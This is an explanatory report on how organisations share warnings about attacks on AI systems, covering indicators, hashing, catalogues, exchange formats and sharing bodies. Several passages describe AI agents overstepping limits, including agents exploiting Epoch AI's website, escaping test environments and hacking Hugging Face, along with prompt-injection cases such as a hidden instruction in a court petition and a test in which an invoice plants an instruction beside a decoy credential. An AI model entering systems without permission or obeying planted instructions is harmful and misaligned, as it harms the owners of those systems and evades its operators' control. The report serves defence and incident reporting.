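| What to search for | A file whose SHA-256 hash begins 9f2c41d7 (full hash attached), the repository name, and connections to 192.0.2.44. |
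| What to do | Disconnect any machine that loaded the file and save its logs. Cancel every key it held, then check whether anyone has used those keys since 27 February. |
| Sent | 3 March, 14:00 UTC. Next update by 5 March. |

Most recipients will never have used the repository, so the exposure field lets them finish quickly. They should still search for the hash, because someone may have copied the file to an internal server under a new name. They also need the start date, because a company that searched only the past 24 hours of its logs would miss a machine that loaded the file on 28 February.

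The sender gives separate confidence levels for what the file does and for its link to an earlier attack, because the two claims rest on different evidence. Running the file shows what it does, but the link might be based on similar code, which another criminal could have copied. If the warning gave a single "high" rating for both, recipients might spend days looking for traces of the wrong group.

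The recommended steps have to fit the attack. Deleting the file would not help much, since the thief would still have the keys. An engineer who wiped the machine before saving its logs would destroy the record of what the code sent out.

A mistaken warning can harm innocent people. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists an allegation that an AI-assisted threat report from Koi Security led to MeetingTV's internet domains being blocked. A sender who names a repository or network address should include the evidence and a contact for corrections.

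### Indicators for AI systems

Some indicators from ordinary computer security also work for AI. Krawczyk and colleagues reproduce a list of malicious models on Hugging Face from the security company ReversingLabs. The list gives each file's repository name, format and hash. The repository glockr1/ballr7, for example, has separate hashes for a PyTorch file and a Pickle file. An organisation that already keeps the hashes of its own model files can check them against such a list almost instantly.

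Names and network addresses go out of date faster. An attacker who loses one Hugging Face account can open another under a new name. Krawczyk and colleagues also show four network addresses from an investigation of nine malicious models, all by one Hugging Face user. The last recorded attack from one address was in 2019, and from another in 2022. The other two had no recorded attacks and belonged to research networks in Sri Lanka and South Korea. Blocking all four might have stopped an attack, or might only have cut off some researchers. Senders should give the dates of known activity with each address.

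Other indicators are specific to AI:

- A tokenizer fingerprint summarises the vocabulary that a model uses to split text into tokens. Developers who adapt an existing model usually keep its tokenizer, so the fingerprint can help show which model a file came from.
- A weight fingerprint summarises the learned numbers, or how they are arranged in layers. It may still identify a model that someone has renamed or saved in another format.
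- A dataset pattern is a feature that poisoned documents share, such as a rare phrase that triggers a backdoor.
- A modified training script can reveal interference with how a model learns, such as a new line that exempts one website from the data filter.

These four are still largely proposals. Krawczyk and colleagues reviewed other research and did not test any indicator on live attacks. They leave that testing to future studies, which will have few documented cases of malicious models to use.

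### Matching files that have changed

A file hash identifies one exact file, so it stops matching after the smallest change. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. If one bit of the file changes, about half the bits of the hash change, so the new hash looks nothing like the old one. An attacker could slightly alter one of a model's billions of weights and upload the file again. The malicious code would still run, but a search for the old hash would not find the new file. Converting a poisoned model to another format also changes its hash, even though the backdoor may survive.

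Fuzzy hashing looks for partial matches. In a simple version, software cuts a file into pieces and hashes each one. If an attacker changes 3 of 200 pieces, the other 197 still match, for a score of 98.5%. Krawczyk and colleagues discuss two more advanced methods from malware analysis, TLSH and LZJD, which reduce each file to a short digest and calculate how similar two digests are.

Fuzzy hashing should work well when the attacker has edited only a small part of a file. It may do worse on model weights, because a little further training can change nearly every weight slightly. Almost every piece of the file would then be different, even though the model behaved much as before.

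Deep hashing compares features of the model instead of the raw contents of the file. Software extracts features such as the weights, the arrangement of layers and the tokenizer. A neural network then converts them into a short code of zeros and ones, and it is trained to give similar inputs similar codes. Two codes of equal length can be compared by their Hamming distance, which is the number of positions at which they differ.

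| Model | Code | Hamming distance from the known model |
|---|---|---|
| Known malicious model | 1011 0010 1101 0110 | 0 |
| New model A | 1011 0110 1101 0010 | 2 |
| New model B | 0110 1011 0001 1100 | 9 |

If a security team inspects every model within a distance of 3, it will inspect model A and ignore model B.

A real search needs longer codes. Of the 65,536 possible 16-bit codes, 697 are within a distance of 3 of the known one, so an unrelated model with a random code would match about 1.1% of the time. A repository of a million models would produce more than 10,000 false matches. With 64-bit codes and a limit of 12, which is the same proportion of the code, a random match would occur about once in 4.4 million comparisons.

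But the codes of real models are not random, because many public models are adaptations of a few popular ones, and a method designed to preserve similarity will give them all similar codes. If an attacker hides a backdoor in a copy of a popular model, thousands of harmless copies may match it closely. A close match shows only that two models are probably related, so someone still has to check whether the new one is harmful.

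An exact match with a confirmed malicious file can justify blocking the file automatically, while a similarity match is better for choosing which files to inspect. Krawczyk and colleagues suggest combining exact searches for hashes and repository names with similarity scores from several methods. The sender also has to name the hashing method and its version, because codes from different neural networks are not comparable. An attacker who obtains the hashing network can keep adjusting a model until its code is far enough from the original's to avoid a match. Much of the evidence in the review comes from conventional malware or general research on hashing, so it is unclear how well these methods would find altered AI models.

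### What the public catalogues record

A sender can keep a warning short by citing an entry in a public catalogue. The four main catalogues for AI record different things.

| Catalogue | What one entry describes | How a warning can use it |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | A method of attacking AI, or a case in which someone used one | To name the attacker's method in standard terms |
| AVID | A failure that someone observed in an AI system, with evidence | To help recipients reproduce the failure |
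| AI Incident Database | A harm or near harm involving AI | To show what happened in similar cases |
| CVE | A flaw in a particular product | To tell recipients which software versions to look for |

ATLAS has grown quickly. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies as of September 2025. EC-Council, which certifies security professionals, later counted 170 techniques, probably including sub-techniques, and 57 case studies. ATLAS also grades the evidence for each technique, which helps a recipient decide how urgent a warning is. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research, and "realized" means attackers have used it.

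Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that MITRE, the US non-profit behind ATLAS, now updates it every month. MITRE has also published its first Rapid Response Report, part of an effort to analyse new incidents faster. ATLAS is still much less developed than ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on conventional systems. ATT&CK had 703 detection strategies for company networks by October 2026, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). ATLAS mainly contains tactics, techniques, mitigations and case studies, according to MITRE's *ATLAS Data*, so its users may have to write their own detection rules.

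Krawczyk and colleagues counted ten reports in AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, but that count is already out of date. By late March 2026, the report numbers for that year in AVID's *Database* had reached 709. Much of the increase came from automated tests. One scan of Moonshot's Kimi K2 produced 88 reports, one for each type of test. More than 90 others repeat CVE entries, many of them for OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. Adding the two catalogues' totals would therefore count these flaws twice.

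AVID's list of vulnerabilities has not grown beyond 40. Majumdar explains in *What's New in AVID* that it has stopped adding them because the field has not agreed on what an AI vulnerability is. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted also made common terminology a priority. Without common terms, one company may report a successful jailbreak as a vulnerability while another treats it as ordinary misuse.

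The AI Incident Database had 1,366 incidents in March 2026, and its newest entry in mid-November was number 1,828. Few entries are about attacks on AI. Of the 148 incidents added between May and July, Atherton puts only 11 in the group for agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse, compared with 27 in the group for scams and impersonation. Some of the 11 are attacks that used AI against other targets. One of the others is an attack on AI, in which a petition to a Brazilian labour court reportedly contained a hidden prompt injection.

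Atherton cautions against treating the groups as a measure of how often harms occur. For example, the database gained a cluster of incidents from Kosovo because he searched for earlier cases there. Entries can also appear years after the event. Krawczyk and colleagues found that the optional fields, which include the attacker's intent, are often empty. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes using language models to classify the incidents instead, and reports a pilot study that compared eight models with expert reviewers. The OECD's monitor is much larger, with about 18,900 incidents and hazards, but it draws them from news articles, which rarely contain anything a security team can search for.

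CVE is the most useful of the four for finding exposed software, because each entry identifies a product and usually the affected versions. It covers AI attacks only when they involve a flaw in a product. For example, one entry describes hidden instructions in documentation that could make the coding agent Cursor write files where it should not. AVID lists no CVE number for its many jailbreaks or for its reports of ways around safety filters from Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia.

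None of the four is mainly a list of malicious files, so the hash in the sample warning would have to come from the sender's own investigation or from a security company's list.

### Formats that software can read

Large organisations receive too many indicators for staff to enter by hand, but their software can read indicators directly in a standard format called Structured Threat Information Expression (STIX). In STIX 2.1, the sample warning would become several objects. An indicator object would contain the hash and the date from which the indicator is valid, and could include an expiry date and a confidence score from 0 to 100. A malware object would describe the program that steals keys, and a relationship object would link the two. A recipient who found the file could send back a "sighting", which would help the sender see how far the file had spread.

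Trusted Automated Exchange of Intelligence Information (TAXII) is the companion standard for sending these objects over the internet. The sender puts them in a collection on a server, and each recipient's software regularly checks for new ones. If the software checks once an hour, the average delay is half an hour, and a fast theft of weights can take less time than that.

STIX was designed with conventional attacks in mind. The standard includes objects for files, network addresses and software, but none for a tokenizer, a weight fingerprint or a malicious prompt. Groups can add these through extensions, but a recipient's software can use the new fields only if it supports the same extension. An AI developer and a bank that both use STIX might therefore be unable to exchange a weight fingerprint.

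Connecting a warning to the catalogues is easier. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* notes that ATLAS is available in STIX 2.1, so a sender can link an indicator to the technique behind it. AVID shares its classification schemes in the format of MISP, an open-source platform for exchanging threat intelligence. Majumdar says this lets organisations apply their own schemes to AVID's records.

These formats speed up the delivery of a warning more than the response to it. A STIX message can include advice to disconnect a machine and cancel its keys, but the standard supports this mainly as text, so a person usually has to read the advice and carry it out.

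### Limits on sharing

The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) tells recipients how far they may pass a warning on. The sender chooses one of five labels:

| Label | Who may receive the warning |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals to whom the sender gave it |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, plus clients who need to know |
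| TLP:GREEN | The wider security community, but not through public channels |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) depends on trust and is not in itself legally binding. Companies are more willing to describe an attack if they expect recipients to respect the protocol's limits on sharing, because leaked details may embarrass a victim or show the attacker what investigators know.

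A strict label can also keep a warning from someone who could act on it. If the sample warning were TLP:RED, the analyst who received it could not give the hash to the engineer who runs the model server. Under TLP:AMBER+STRICT, a cloud company could search its own machines but could not tell customers they had loaded the file. The secrecy rules before Pearl Harbor caused a similar problem. One solution is to write two versions, a TLP:CLEAR one with the hash and the recommended steps, and a TLP:AMBER one with details about the victims.

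TLP does not cover what recipients may do with an indicator. An analyst who connects to the attacker's server, or uploads the file to a public scanning site, may reveal that someone has discovered the attack. A separate scheme, the Permissible Actions Protocol, has labels for which actions are allowed, or the sender can write "do not contact this address".

### Failures that leave no signature

Recipients can search for the file in the sample warning by its hash. An agent that misuses access it already has may leave nothing comparable to search for. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says agent failures are often behavioural and variable, "with no signature to match and no fix to deploy".

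An entry in the AI Incident Database describes how, in late October 2026, agents operated by Trajectory Labs, a safety-testing company, attempted to exploit the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation. Epoch's report did not name the models because Epoch had not independently verified which ones were involved. Leaving out the names was fair to the developers, but other companies could not tell from the report whether they were running the same models.

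One proposed answer is to share ways of detecting the behaviour. A draft plan for the Shared AI Findings Exchange, which the next section covers, includes publishing reusable tests and detection rules.

A detection rule might raise an alarm when an agent reads an outside document and then, during the same task, tries a credential that nobody issued for that task. The rule would work however the instruction hidden in the document was worded. A STIX indicator can already carry a rule written in Sigma, a common format for searching logs. But the recipient must record the same events in a form that the rule can use. A company that logs its agents' actions but not what they read could not apply this rule.

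A shared test would recreate the situation, for example by giving the agent an invoice that contains a hidden instruction and placing a decoy credential within its reach. Each company could then run the test on its own agent. One run would prove little, since an agent may behave differently the next time. If the failure occurs in 2% of runs, a tester who tries 20 times has a one-in-three chance of seeing it, and needs about 150 runs for a 95% chance.

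MITRE has begun to build tests of this kind. Cunningham and Dotter describe scripts that simulate attacks on AI systems, starting with prompt injection against a company's chatbot. Users can choose which model to test. MITRE plans to release the code publicly.

The quality of shared material is uneven. Krawczyk and colleagues report that the security company HiddenLayer evaluated 11 collections of prompt injections and recommended only four. One of the others, HackAPrompt, contains 602,000 samples but has no labels to show which are attacks, so a detector's false positive rate measured on it would be meaningless.

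Publishing a test also lets attackers practise on it. Developers may train a model to pass the published version without fixing the underlying weakness, so whoever writes the test should keep some variants private. Krell expects near misses to be the most valuable material for such tests. An agent that probes a boundary and fails does no damage, so its operator has little reason to tell anyone, although another company's agent might succeed.

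## The bodies that pass warnings on

A company that finds an attack on its AI can warn its own customers and suppliers, but it rarely knows who else the attacker is targeting. Sharing bodies help by collecting reports from many organisations, removing details that the senders want to keep private, and passing on what others can use. The best-known kind is the information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), whose members exchange threat intelligence, which is collected and analysed information about attackers, their methods and the traces they leave. Most ISACs serve a single sector, such as banking, water or healthcare.

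Experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked information and incident sharing second in importance, after a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI. It ranked sixth for cost-effectiveness, a score that also accounts for the effort required and the work already under way. Fourteen people took part in the scoring workshop, and seven others judged how difficult each area would be to carry out. The rankings therefore reflect what a small group of specialists thinks the field needs and do not measure whether sharing stops attacks.

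### Sharing among frontier developers

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body for companies that build frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose ones. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 all its members signed an agreement to share information about risks to and from their models.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists what members may share. They can report vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks or data poisoning, and threats, including likely attackers and indicators of attempts to break into a model or manipulate it. They can also report "capabilities of concern", such as a model's ability to help someone develop a biological weapon, though these reports are mainly about the misuse of AI.

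The Forum spent about a year working with its members' technical staff and lawyers to decide what competitors could safely tell each other. In the meantime, when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published its threat reports, the Forum made sure researchers at the other companies heard about them.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that by February 2026 members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also turned some of this material into guidance and test data on biology and computer security prompts that could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. The Forum says the exchange helped members make their models safer. But the update does not give the number of warnings, how quickly they arrived or whether any of them stopped an attack, so outsiders cannot verify that claim.

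Members reportedly began exchanging data on distillation in April 2026. This could be useful because one proxy service may resell access to several companies' models. If Anthropic links 300 accounts to such a service through their payment cards and network addresses, Google can search its own customer records for the same cards and addresses. The results are hard to judge from outside. The large Alibaba and Moonshot campaigns against Claude came later, so the exchange did not prevent big campaigns, but it may have helped the companies find them sooner.

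The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists an issue brief, published in May, on information sharing, incident reporting and incident response. In February the Forum had promised to make its practices compatible with new reporting systems as they appeared. It also planned to pilot sharing with companies outside the Forum, starting with other frontier developers. A hospital that runs a chatbot, or a small company that adapts open models, would still have to wait for someone to publish the warning. Gekker and colleagues describe the Forum as partial infrastructure, with gaps in participation, security depth and day-to-day operational sharing.

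### A proposed exchange for agent failures

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) would admit a much wider group. The Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, published a draft plan for it on 4 August 2026 and asked for comments. The draft invites AI developers, companies that use AI, cloud providers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure. Government agencies could attend as observers but would have no control.

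According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would have to report any case in which an AI system enters or exploits someone else's system without permission or breaches confidential information. They would also have to report an AI system that keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorised. Both requirements would apply whatever the agent intended, even if it believed it was in a simulation.

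By the same reasoning, members would have to report an agent that broke into a supplier's system because of a prompt injection. SAFE would therefore collect reports of some attacks on AI as well as cases of agents misbehaving on their own. The rules would apparently not cover a person who copied model weights with a stolen token, since no AI system did the copying.

Under the draft, members would notify affected organisations as soon as possible. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, reports a 72-hour limit for telling customers about a credible data exposure. A confidential report to SAFE would follow within four business days, a preliminary factual report within 30 days where appropriate, and an update on repairs within 90 days.

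Four business days is slow for a warning. OpenAI had stopped the July surge of extraction attempts two days before a report to SAFE would have been due, had the draft's list of reportable events included distillation. In this design, the direct notice to affected organisations is the early warning, and the report to SAFE mainly helps prevent similar incidents later.

SAFE would analyse the reports for safeguards that fail repeatedly and recommend better ones. According to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), the analysis would cover everything around an agent, including its tools, its monitoring and the people who operate it. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, wants representatives from across the industry to govern SAFE so that no vendor controls the findings.

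Members would also report some near misses, which are attacks or failures that did no harm because something stopped them or they came to nothing on their own. Deciding which ones to report is difficult. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts any event that could have led to harm but did not, and notes that by July 2025 there was no consensus on what an AI "incident" was. Under a definition that broad, a company whose classifier blocks 500 injection attempts a week would have to write up all of them. A narrower rule might cover only cases where luck or a single remaining safeguard prevented the harm, such as when an agent obeyed a hidden instruction but the password it found had expired.

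The alliance's model is NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects voluntary, confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others. They have good reason to report, because the US aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. Justin Boitano of Nvidia also compared an agent's harness, the software that connects it to its tools, to a flight recorder. Flight recorders are separate from NASA's system, and investigators read them after a crash.

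SAFE has no formal protection of this kind (the next section covers the law). The alliance is relying on security specialists' habit of sharing, and Julien Soriano of Nvidia told Axios there had been very little pushback. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic belongs to the alliance, even though escapes by their agents during tests helped prompt the proposal. Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had hacked, helped write the draft. An exchange that gets reports from the victims of such incidents, but not from the developers who hold the agents' logs, would struggle to find out why the incidents happened.

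### CISA and the planned AI-ISAC

In the United States, companies usually share cyber threat information with the government through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security. In January 2025 CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which brings officials and companies together, published its AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook. The playbook explains how a company can voluntarily report an attack on an AI system or a vulnerability in one, and includes checklists of what to send. CISA can then analyse the report, compare it with others and alert agencies and companies, within the sharing limits the sender has set.

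CISA tested these ideas in two exercises with companies in 2024, before it published the playbook. Exercises show whether people understand a procedure, but handling a real report also takes a CISA analyst with enough time and knowledge. IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left* reports that more than a third of the agency's staff had left by the end of 2025. Cybersecurity Dive reports that those who left included many key experts in areas such as AI security.

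An industry source in Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) said the cuts had made it harder for companies to know who to share threat intelligence with. The source also thought the remaining employees had less freedom to work with industry than before. One anonymous source is weak evidence, but the staffing figures make the complaint plausible.

CISA is hiring again. The White House says the agency has added more than 200 people and expects over 400 more, which would replace roughly 600 of the 1,000 or so who left early in the administration. About 250 prospective employees were waiting for security clearances in September 2026. New staff will also need time to rebuild the personal contacts that companies rely on when they have something sensitive to report.

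President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also called for a dedicated body, an AI-ISAC, to share "AI-security threat information and intelligence" across critical infrastructure. The Department of Homeland Security, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the Commerce Department, and the Office of the National Cyber Director at the White House were to set it up. Cybersecurity Dive notes that it would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of an infrastructure sector. AI companies would probably exchange information about threats and brief the government, which could then alert other businesses.

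Seven months later, in February 2026, the AI-ISAC was still a draft memo. Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official who later became its acting director, said there were several options and no timetable. In Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, he said the government did not want to duplicate what companies already had. In July 2026, Gekker and colleagues still described an AI-focused ISAC as something to create. The White House has since announced that it will reorganise its cyber teams, including the Office of the National Cyber Director, one of the AI-ISAC's three founders.

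### Gold Eagle and flaws found by AI

The government moved much faster to set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. An executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026 required it, and the White House announced it on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) describes it as a joint project of the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon. AI companies, security companies and providers of essential services such as banks and utilities use it to coordinate their work.

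The Gold Eagle platform was created because advanced models can find so many software flaws that they overwhelm the people who fix them. Three companies might use three models to scan the same open-source library, find the same 200 flaws and send its volunteer maintainers 600 reports. Gold Eagle is meant to remove the duplicates and check that the flaws are real. A team of government and industry engineers then decides which to fix first. MeriTalk's *New ‘Gold Eagle’ Platform to Fight Cyber Vulnerabilities, White House Says* reports that the platform was already receiving vulnerabilities when the White House announced it.

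Gold Eagle covers flaws that AI has found, usually in ordinary software, which are a separate category from threats to AI. If a model discovers a flaw in the software that controls a water pump, the finding belongs in Gold Eagle even though nobody has attacked an AI system. If someone uses thousands of accounts to copy a model's reasoning, there is no software flaw to submit. The two categories overlap when the flawed software is part of an AI system, such as the LiteLLM gateway.

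It is not clear which organizations take part in Gold Eagle. White House officials told reporters that the partners included open-source software groups and critical infrastructure companies, but declined to name them. Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) quotes the White House cyber director as saying that developers of open-source AI models are included, but it does not name them either. A company that does not know whether its suppliers participate cannot tell whether their flaws are likely to reach the platform. Judging Gold Eagle fairly would require figures on how many flaws it has confirmed and how long the fixes took.

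The June order also gave CISA several jobs, most of which concern using AI for defence. One was to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to security tools, including frontier models where appropriate. Federal News Network's *CISA close to issuing new cyber AI directive* (2026) predicted a binding instruction to federal agencies on securing large language models, which would be directly relevant to attacks against AI. Andersen, however, described the coming instructions in terms of finding and fixing vulnerabilities.

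### The White House task force

On 4 October 2026, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, critical infrastructure operators and civil society groups. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Notizie.it's *Super Intelligence Force*, an Italian news report, lists vice-chairs from the Pentagon, the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office, and members from the National Security Agency (NSA) and the health department. The task force is to examine risks in areas such as finance, energy, transport and water.

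The task force's first mandate lasts 120 days and would end in early February 2027 if it began with the announcement. The White House chief of staff can extend it or transfer the work to another body. At the end, the task force is to report on cyber security gaps, risks to civil liberties and the dangers of excessive regulation, which is closer to the work of a commission than of a warning centre. Companies could reasonably hesitate to set up routine reporting to a body that may not exist in March.

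CISA has no visible part in the White House AI task force. Geller (2026) noted the agency's absence the day after the announcement, in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, and CISA was still missing from public discussion of the task force four weeks later. In *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026), experts warned that without CISA the group could stumble in its work with infrastructure operators, who already know the agency's staff and procedures. CISA may still contribute through its parent, the Department of Homeland Security, which is one of the departments the task force will work with.

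EdexLive's *White House plans cyber overhaul, expands hiring* reports that the White House will place its cyber policy and operations teams under the National Security Council and the Homeland Security Council. No completion date was given. An AI company with an urgent warning would therefore have to choose among CISA, Gold Eagle, the task force and whichever White House office is responsible at the time.

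### Warning services in the UK and the European Union

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) runs a free service called Early Warning, which any UK organisation can join. Members register their public network addresses and domain names. The NCSC checks these against intelligence from public, commercial and confidential sources and notifies a member when one of its addresses appears there. The notice may concern a likely intrusion, a machine that seems to be involved in malicious activity, or a vulnerable service open to the internet.

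An AI company can join, and the service could warn it about a hacked server. If one of the NCSC's sources looks for exposed Ollama servers, members could hear about those too. But the service has to match threats to addresses. It would have no obvious way to warn a developer about distillation, because the hostile requests arrive at an address that is supposed to receive requests. A startup that rents all its computing from a cloud provider may also have few fixed addresses to register.

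The EU's Cyber Solidarity Act, which took effect in February 2025, created the European Cybersecurity Alert System. Each participating member state names a national hub to collect and analyse threat information. Three or more states can set up a cross-border hub, whose members exchange indicators of compromise, vulnerabilities, near misses and attackers' methods. These terms are broad enough to include an attack on an AI model, but the law has no separate category for stolen weights or poisoned training data. Companies would generally deal with their national hub or cyber security agency, so a warning about a French developer's model could pass through two hubs before it reached a Polish user.

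The table applies the published scope of four arrangements to five possible warnings. CISA could receive a voluntary report about any of them.

| Warning | Frontier Model Forum | SAFE draft | Gold Eagle | NCSC Early Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new jailbreak works on a leading model | Yes | Only if an agent then causes an incident | No | No |
| Accounts are collecting answers for distillation | Reportedly yes | No | No | No |
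| A prompt injection makes an agent enter another company's system | Possibly | Yes | No | Only if a source records the victim's address |
| LiteLLM has an unpatched flaw | Possibly | No | Yes, if a participant submits it | Only if a source tests for it |
| A thief is using a stolen token to copy weights | Yes | No | No | Only if a source records the developer's address |

### A new centre or the existing ones

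The IT-ISAC, which serves the information technology industry, opposes a separate centre for AI. Its paper *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that nobody has set up an ISAC for phishing or for customised malware. An ISAC's job is to look at all the threats its members face and tell them which matter most. Sector ISACs also know their members' circumstances and already share information through a national council. The government could send any intelligence it has about AI threats through these channels today.

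This argument is good for attacks that use AI. A bank that receives a convincing fake email needs much the same warning whether a person or a model wrote it, and the banking ISAC is the natural sender. The argument is weaker for attacks on AI, which the IT-ISAC's article hardly discusses. Warning about a backdoor in a popular model may require analysts who can examine weights and training data, and a water company's ISAC is unlikely to employ any. The IT-ISAC also has an interest in the outcome, since a new centre could take over some of its work.

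Gekker and colleagues argue for a dedicated body because existing channels were not built to remove sensitive details from reports of AI incidents and share the reports among competing developers. Few people understand both machine learning and computer security, so it makes sense to bring them together. AI also changes so quickly that a vulnerability may be irrelevant within months, which leaves less time to find the right channel for each report. Their preferred body would combine reporting, analysis and contact with government, and build on early efforts such as the Forum.

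In May 2026, AT&T, Verizon, T-Mobile and five other telecommunications companies founded the C2 ISAC, a centre for sharing information. The industry had already been doing this since 1984 through the Communications ISAC, which included government agencies. T-Mobile's *Eight Leading U.S. Communications Firms Form C2 ISAC to Strengthen Cybersecurity Collaboration* (2026) attributes the move to more complex threats and members' need for faster, more useful information. The heads of security at the eight companies form the first board.

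Supporters of a new AI centre could point out that even an industry with four decades of practice found its existing arrangement insufficient. But the case is also an example of what Andersen wants to avoid. He said in February that the government wanted to get the AI-ISAC right so that industry would not feel the need to set up "a separate, parallel group" later. The Forum and the SAFE proposal are already the beginnings of two such groups for AI companies.

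Dividing the work by type of warning would avoid much of the duplication. Specialists in one AI centre could analyse a poisoned model and write the warning, and the sector ISACs could send it to banks and hospitals in terms their members understand. The extra step takes time, so the centre would need a way to reach everyone directly when an attack was already under way.

### Who should be a member

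A small group of frontier developers has advantages. Its members hold much of the most important security knowledge, face the same attackers and can get to know one another. They are more likely to describe an embarrassing failure to six companies than to 600. Each additional recipient could also leak a jailbreak, and anyone who obtained the Forum's jailbreak collections would have a ready-made set of attacks.

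However, many people at risk are not developers. The owners of exposed Ollama servers range from companies to individuals with a home computer. A malicious model on Hugging Face harms whoever downloads it. Organisations that use AI also see attacks that developers miss, because a prompt injection usually arrives in the user's email or documents. A closed group would receive few reports of these attacks.

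The AI Action Plan instead centred membership on critical infrastructure operators, as the audience for warnings. That would bring warnings to hospitals and power companies, where a compromised AI system could do serious harm. It could also produce a centre that mostly discusses phishing and malware, which infrastructure operators face every day. The plan's wording doesn't make clear what an AI developer that runs no power stations or banks would be expected to contribute.

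Tiered access is one possible solution, and Gekker and colleagues include it among the governance options to study. Developers could exchange working jailbreaks in a small inner group and send a wider group only the signs of an attack and the recommended steps. Hosting companies would be especially useful in the wider group because a handful of them host so many of the exposed Ollama servers. They could reach thousands of owners who would never join a sharing body themselves.

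### Classified intelligence

Intelligence agencies may know about an attack before its target does, for example because they have read a foreign government's messages. Companies can seldom see intelligence reports of this kind. Hersman (2026) argues in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* that knowledge of how hostile actors try to obtain and use dangerous AI capabilities will stay within classified channels unless the government and the developers build a way to share it. She proposes an AI threat fusion centre. A fusion centre is generally a place where staff from several organisations combine what they know.

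Hersman's main example is a dispute over Anthropic's models. On 12 June 2026 the government forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with more safeguards. Anthropic replied that the cause was a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic restored access on 30 June after reaching an agreement with the government. Hersman says the two sides had no shared set of facts and improvised the rules. She expects the next such crisis to involve biology, where companies and government have no established channel for sharing information and few past cases to learn from.

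Hersman is mostly concerned with the misuse of powerful models, but the same channel could carry warnings about attacks on them. An agency might learn that a foreign intelligence service had recruited someone at an AI developer weeks before the developer's logs showed anything unusual. Honeypots and traffic monitors cannot give this kind of early, strategic warning. Hersman notes that several research institutes have made related proposals, including one for a single federal "fusion point" for information about AI risks.

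One objection is that security clearances take a long time, as CISA's queue of recruits shows. Another is that an engineer with a clearance may learn that an attacker is interested in a system but be forbidden to tell the colleague who runs it. Companies also may not trust the government. Hersman herself describes its treatment of Anthropic as seemingly punitive and arbitrary, and a company that fears losing permission to sell its model has a reason to keep quiet about a jailbreak.

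The IT-ISAC replies that trusted processes for passing sensitive intelligence to companies already exist. Agencies often write a report in two parts, with the secret source in one and an unclassified summary in the other. In the summary, an agency might tell a developer to check who has had access to a certain storage system since March, without explaining how it learned of the threat. Gekker and colleagues suggest that the NSA's AI Security Center could publish unclassified information about how foreign states target staff at AI developers. They would also expand clearances, since some intelligence loses its value once the details are removed.

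Recipients can act on such summaries more quickly, but they cannot judge the evidence. A company might accept that for a minor precaution, such as reviewing a list of accounts, but it would probably want to know more before shutting down a product. In those cases, a few staff with security clearance at each developer could read the full report, if the rules let them recommend an action to colleagues without revealing the source.

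### How much shared intelligence overlaps, and how late it is

Researchers have rarely measured how well sharing works for AI, but they have studied threat intelligence feeds for conventional attacks. These feeds are regularly updated lists of indicators, such as malicious network addresses. *Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues, 2019) compared 47 feeds of network addresses and eight of file hashes. It measured how much each feed added to the others and how long an indicator in one feed took to appear in another. Most feeds had little in common, and bigger feeds were not necessarily better.

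Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues (2020), in *A Different Cup of TI?*, found the same pattern in paid intelligence. Two leading vendors' products had almost no overlap with each other or with four large free feeds. Even for 22 groups of attackers that both vendors claimed to follow, only 2.5% to 4.0% of the indicators overlapped on average. When both vendors listed the same indicator, one was about a month behind the other on average.

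Low overlap between sources is an argument for sharing, because each source adds something new. It also suggests that the sources together miss a great deal. Suppose two vendors each list 1,000 indicators for a group of attackers and have 30 in common. The second vendor has found 3% of what the first one found. If it has also found 3% of all the group's indicators, the total would be about 33,000 (1,000 / 0.03). The two lists together contain 1,970 different indicators, which would be about 6% of that total.

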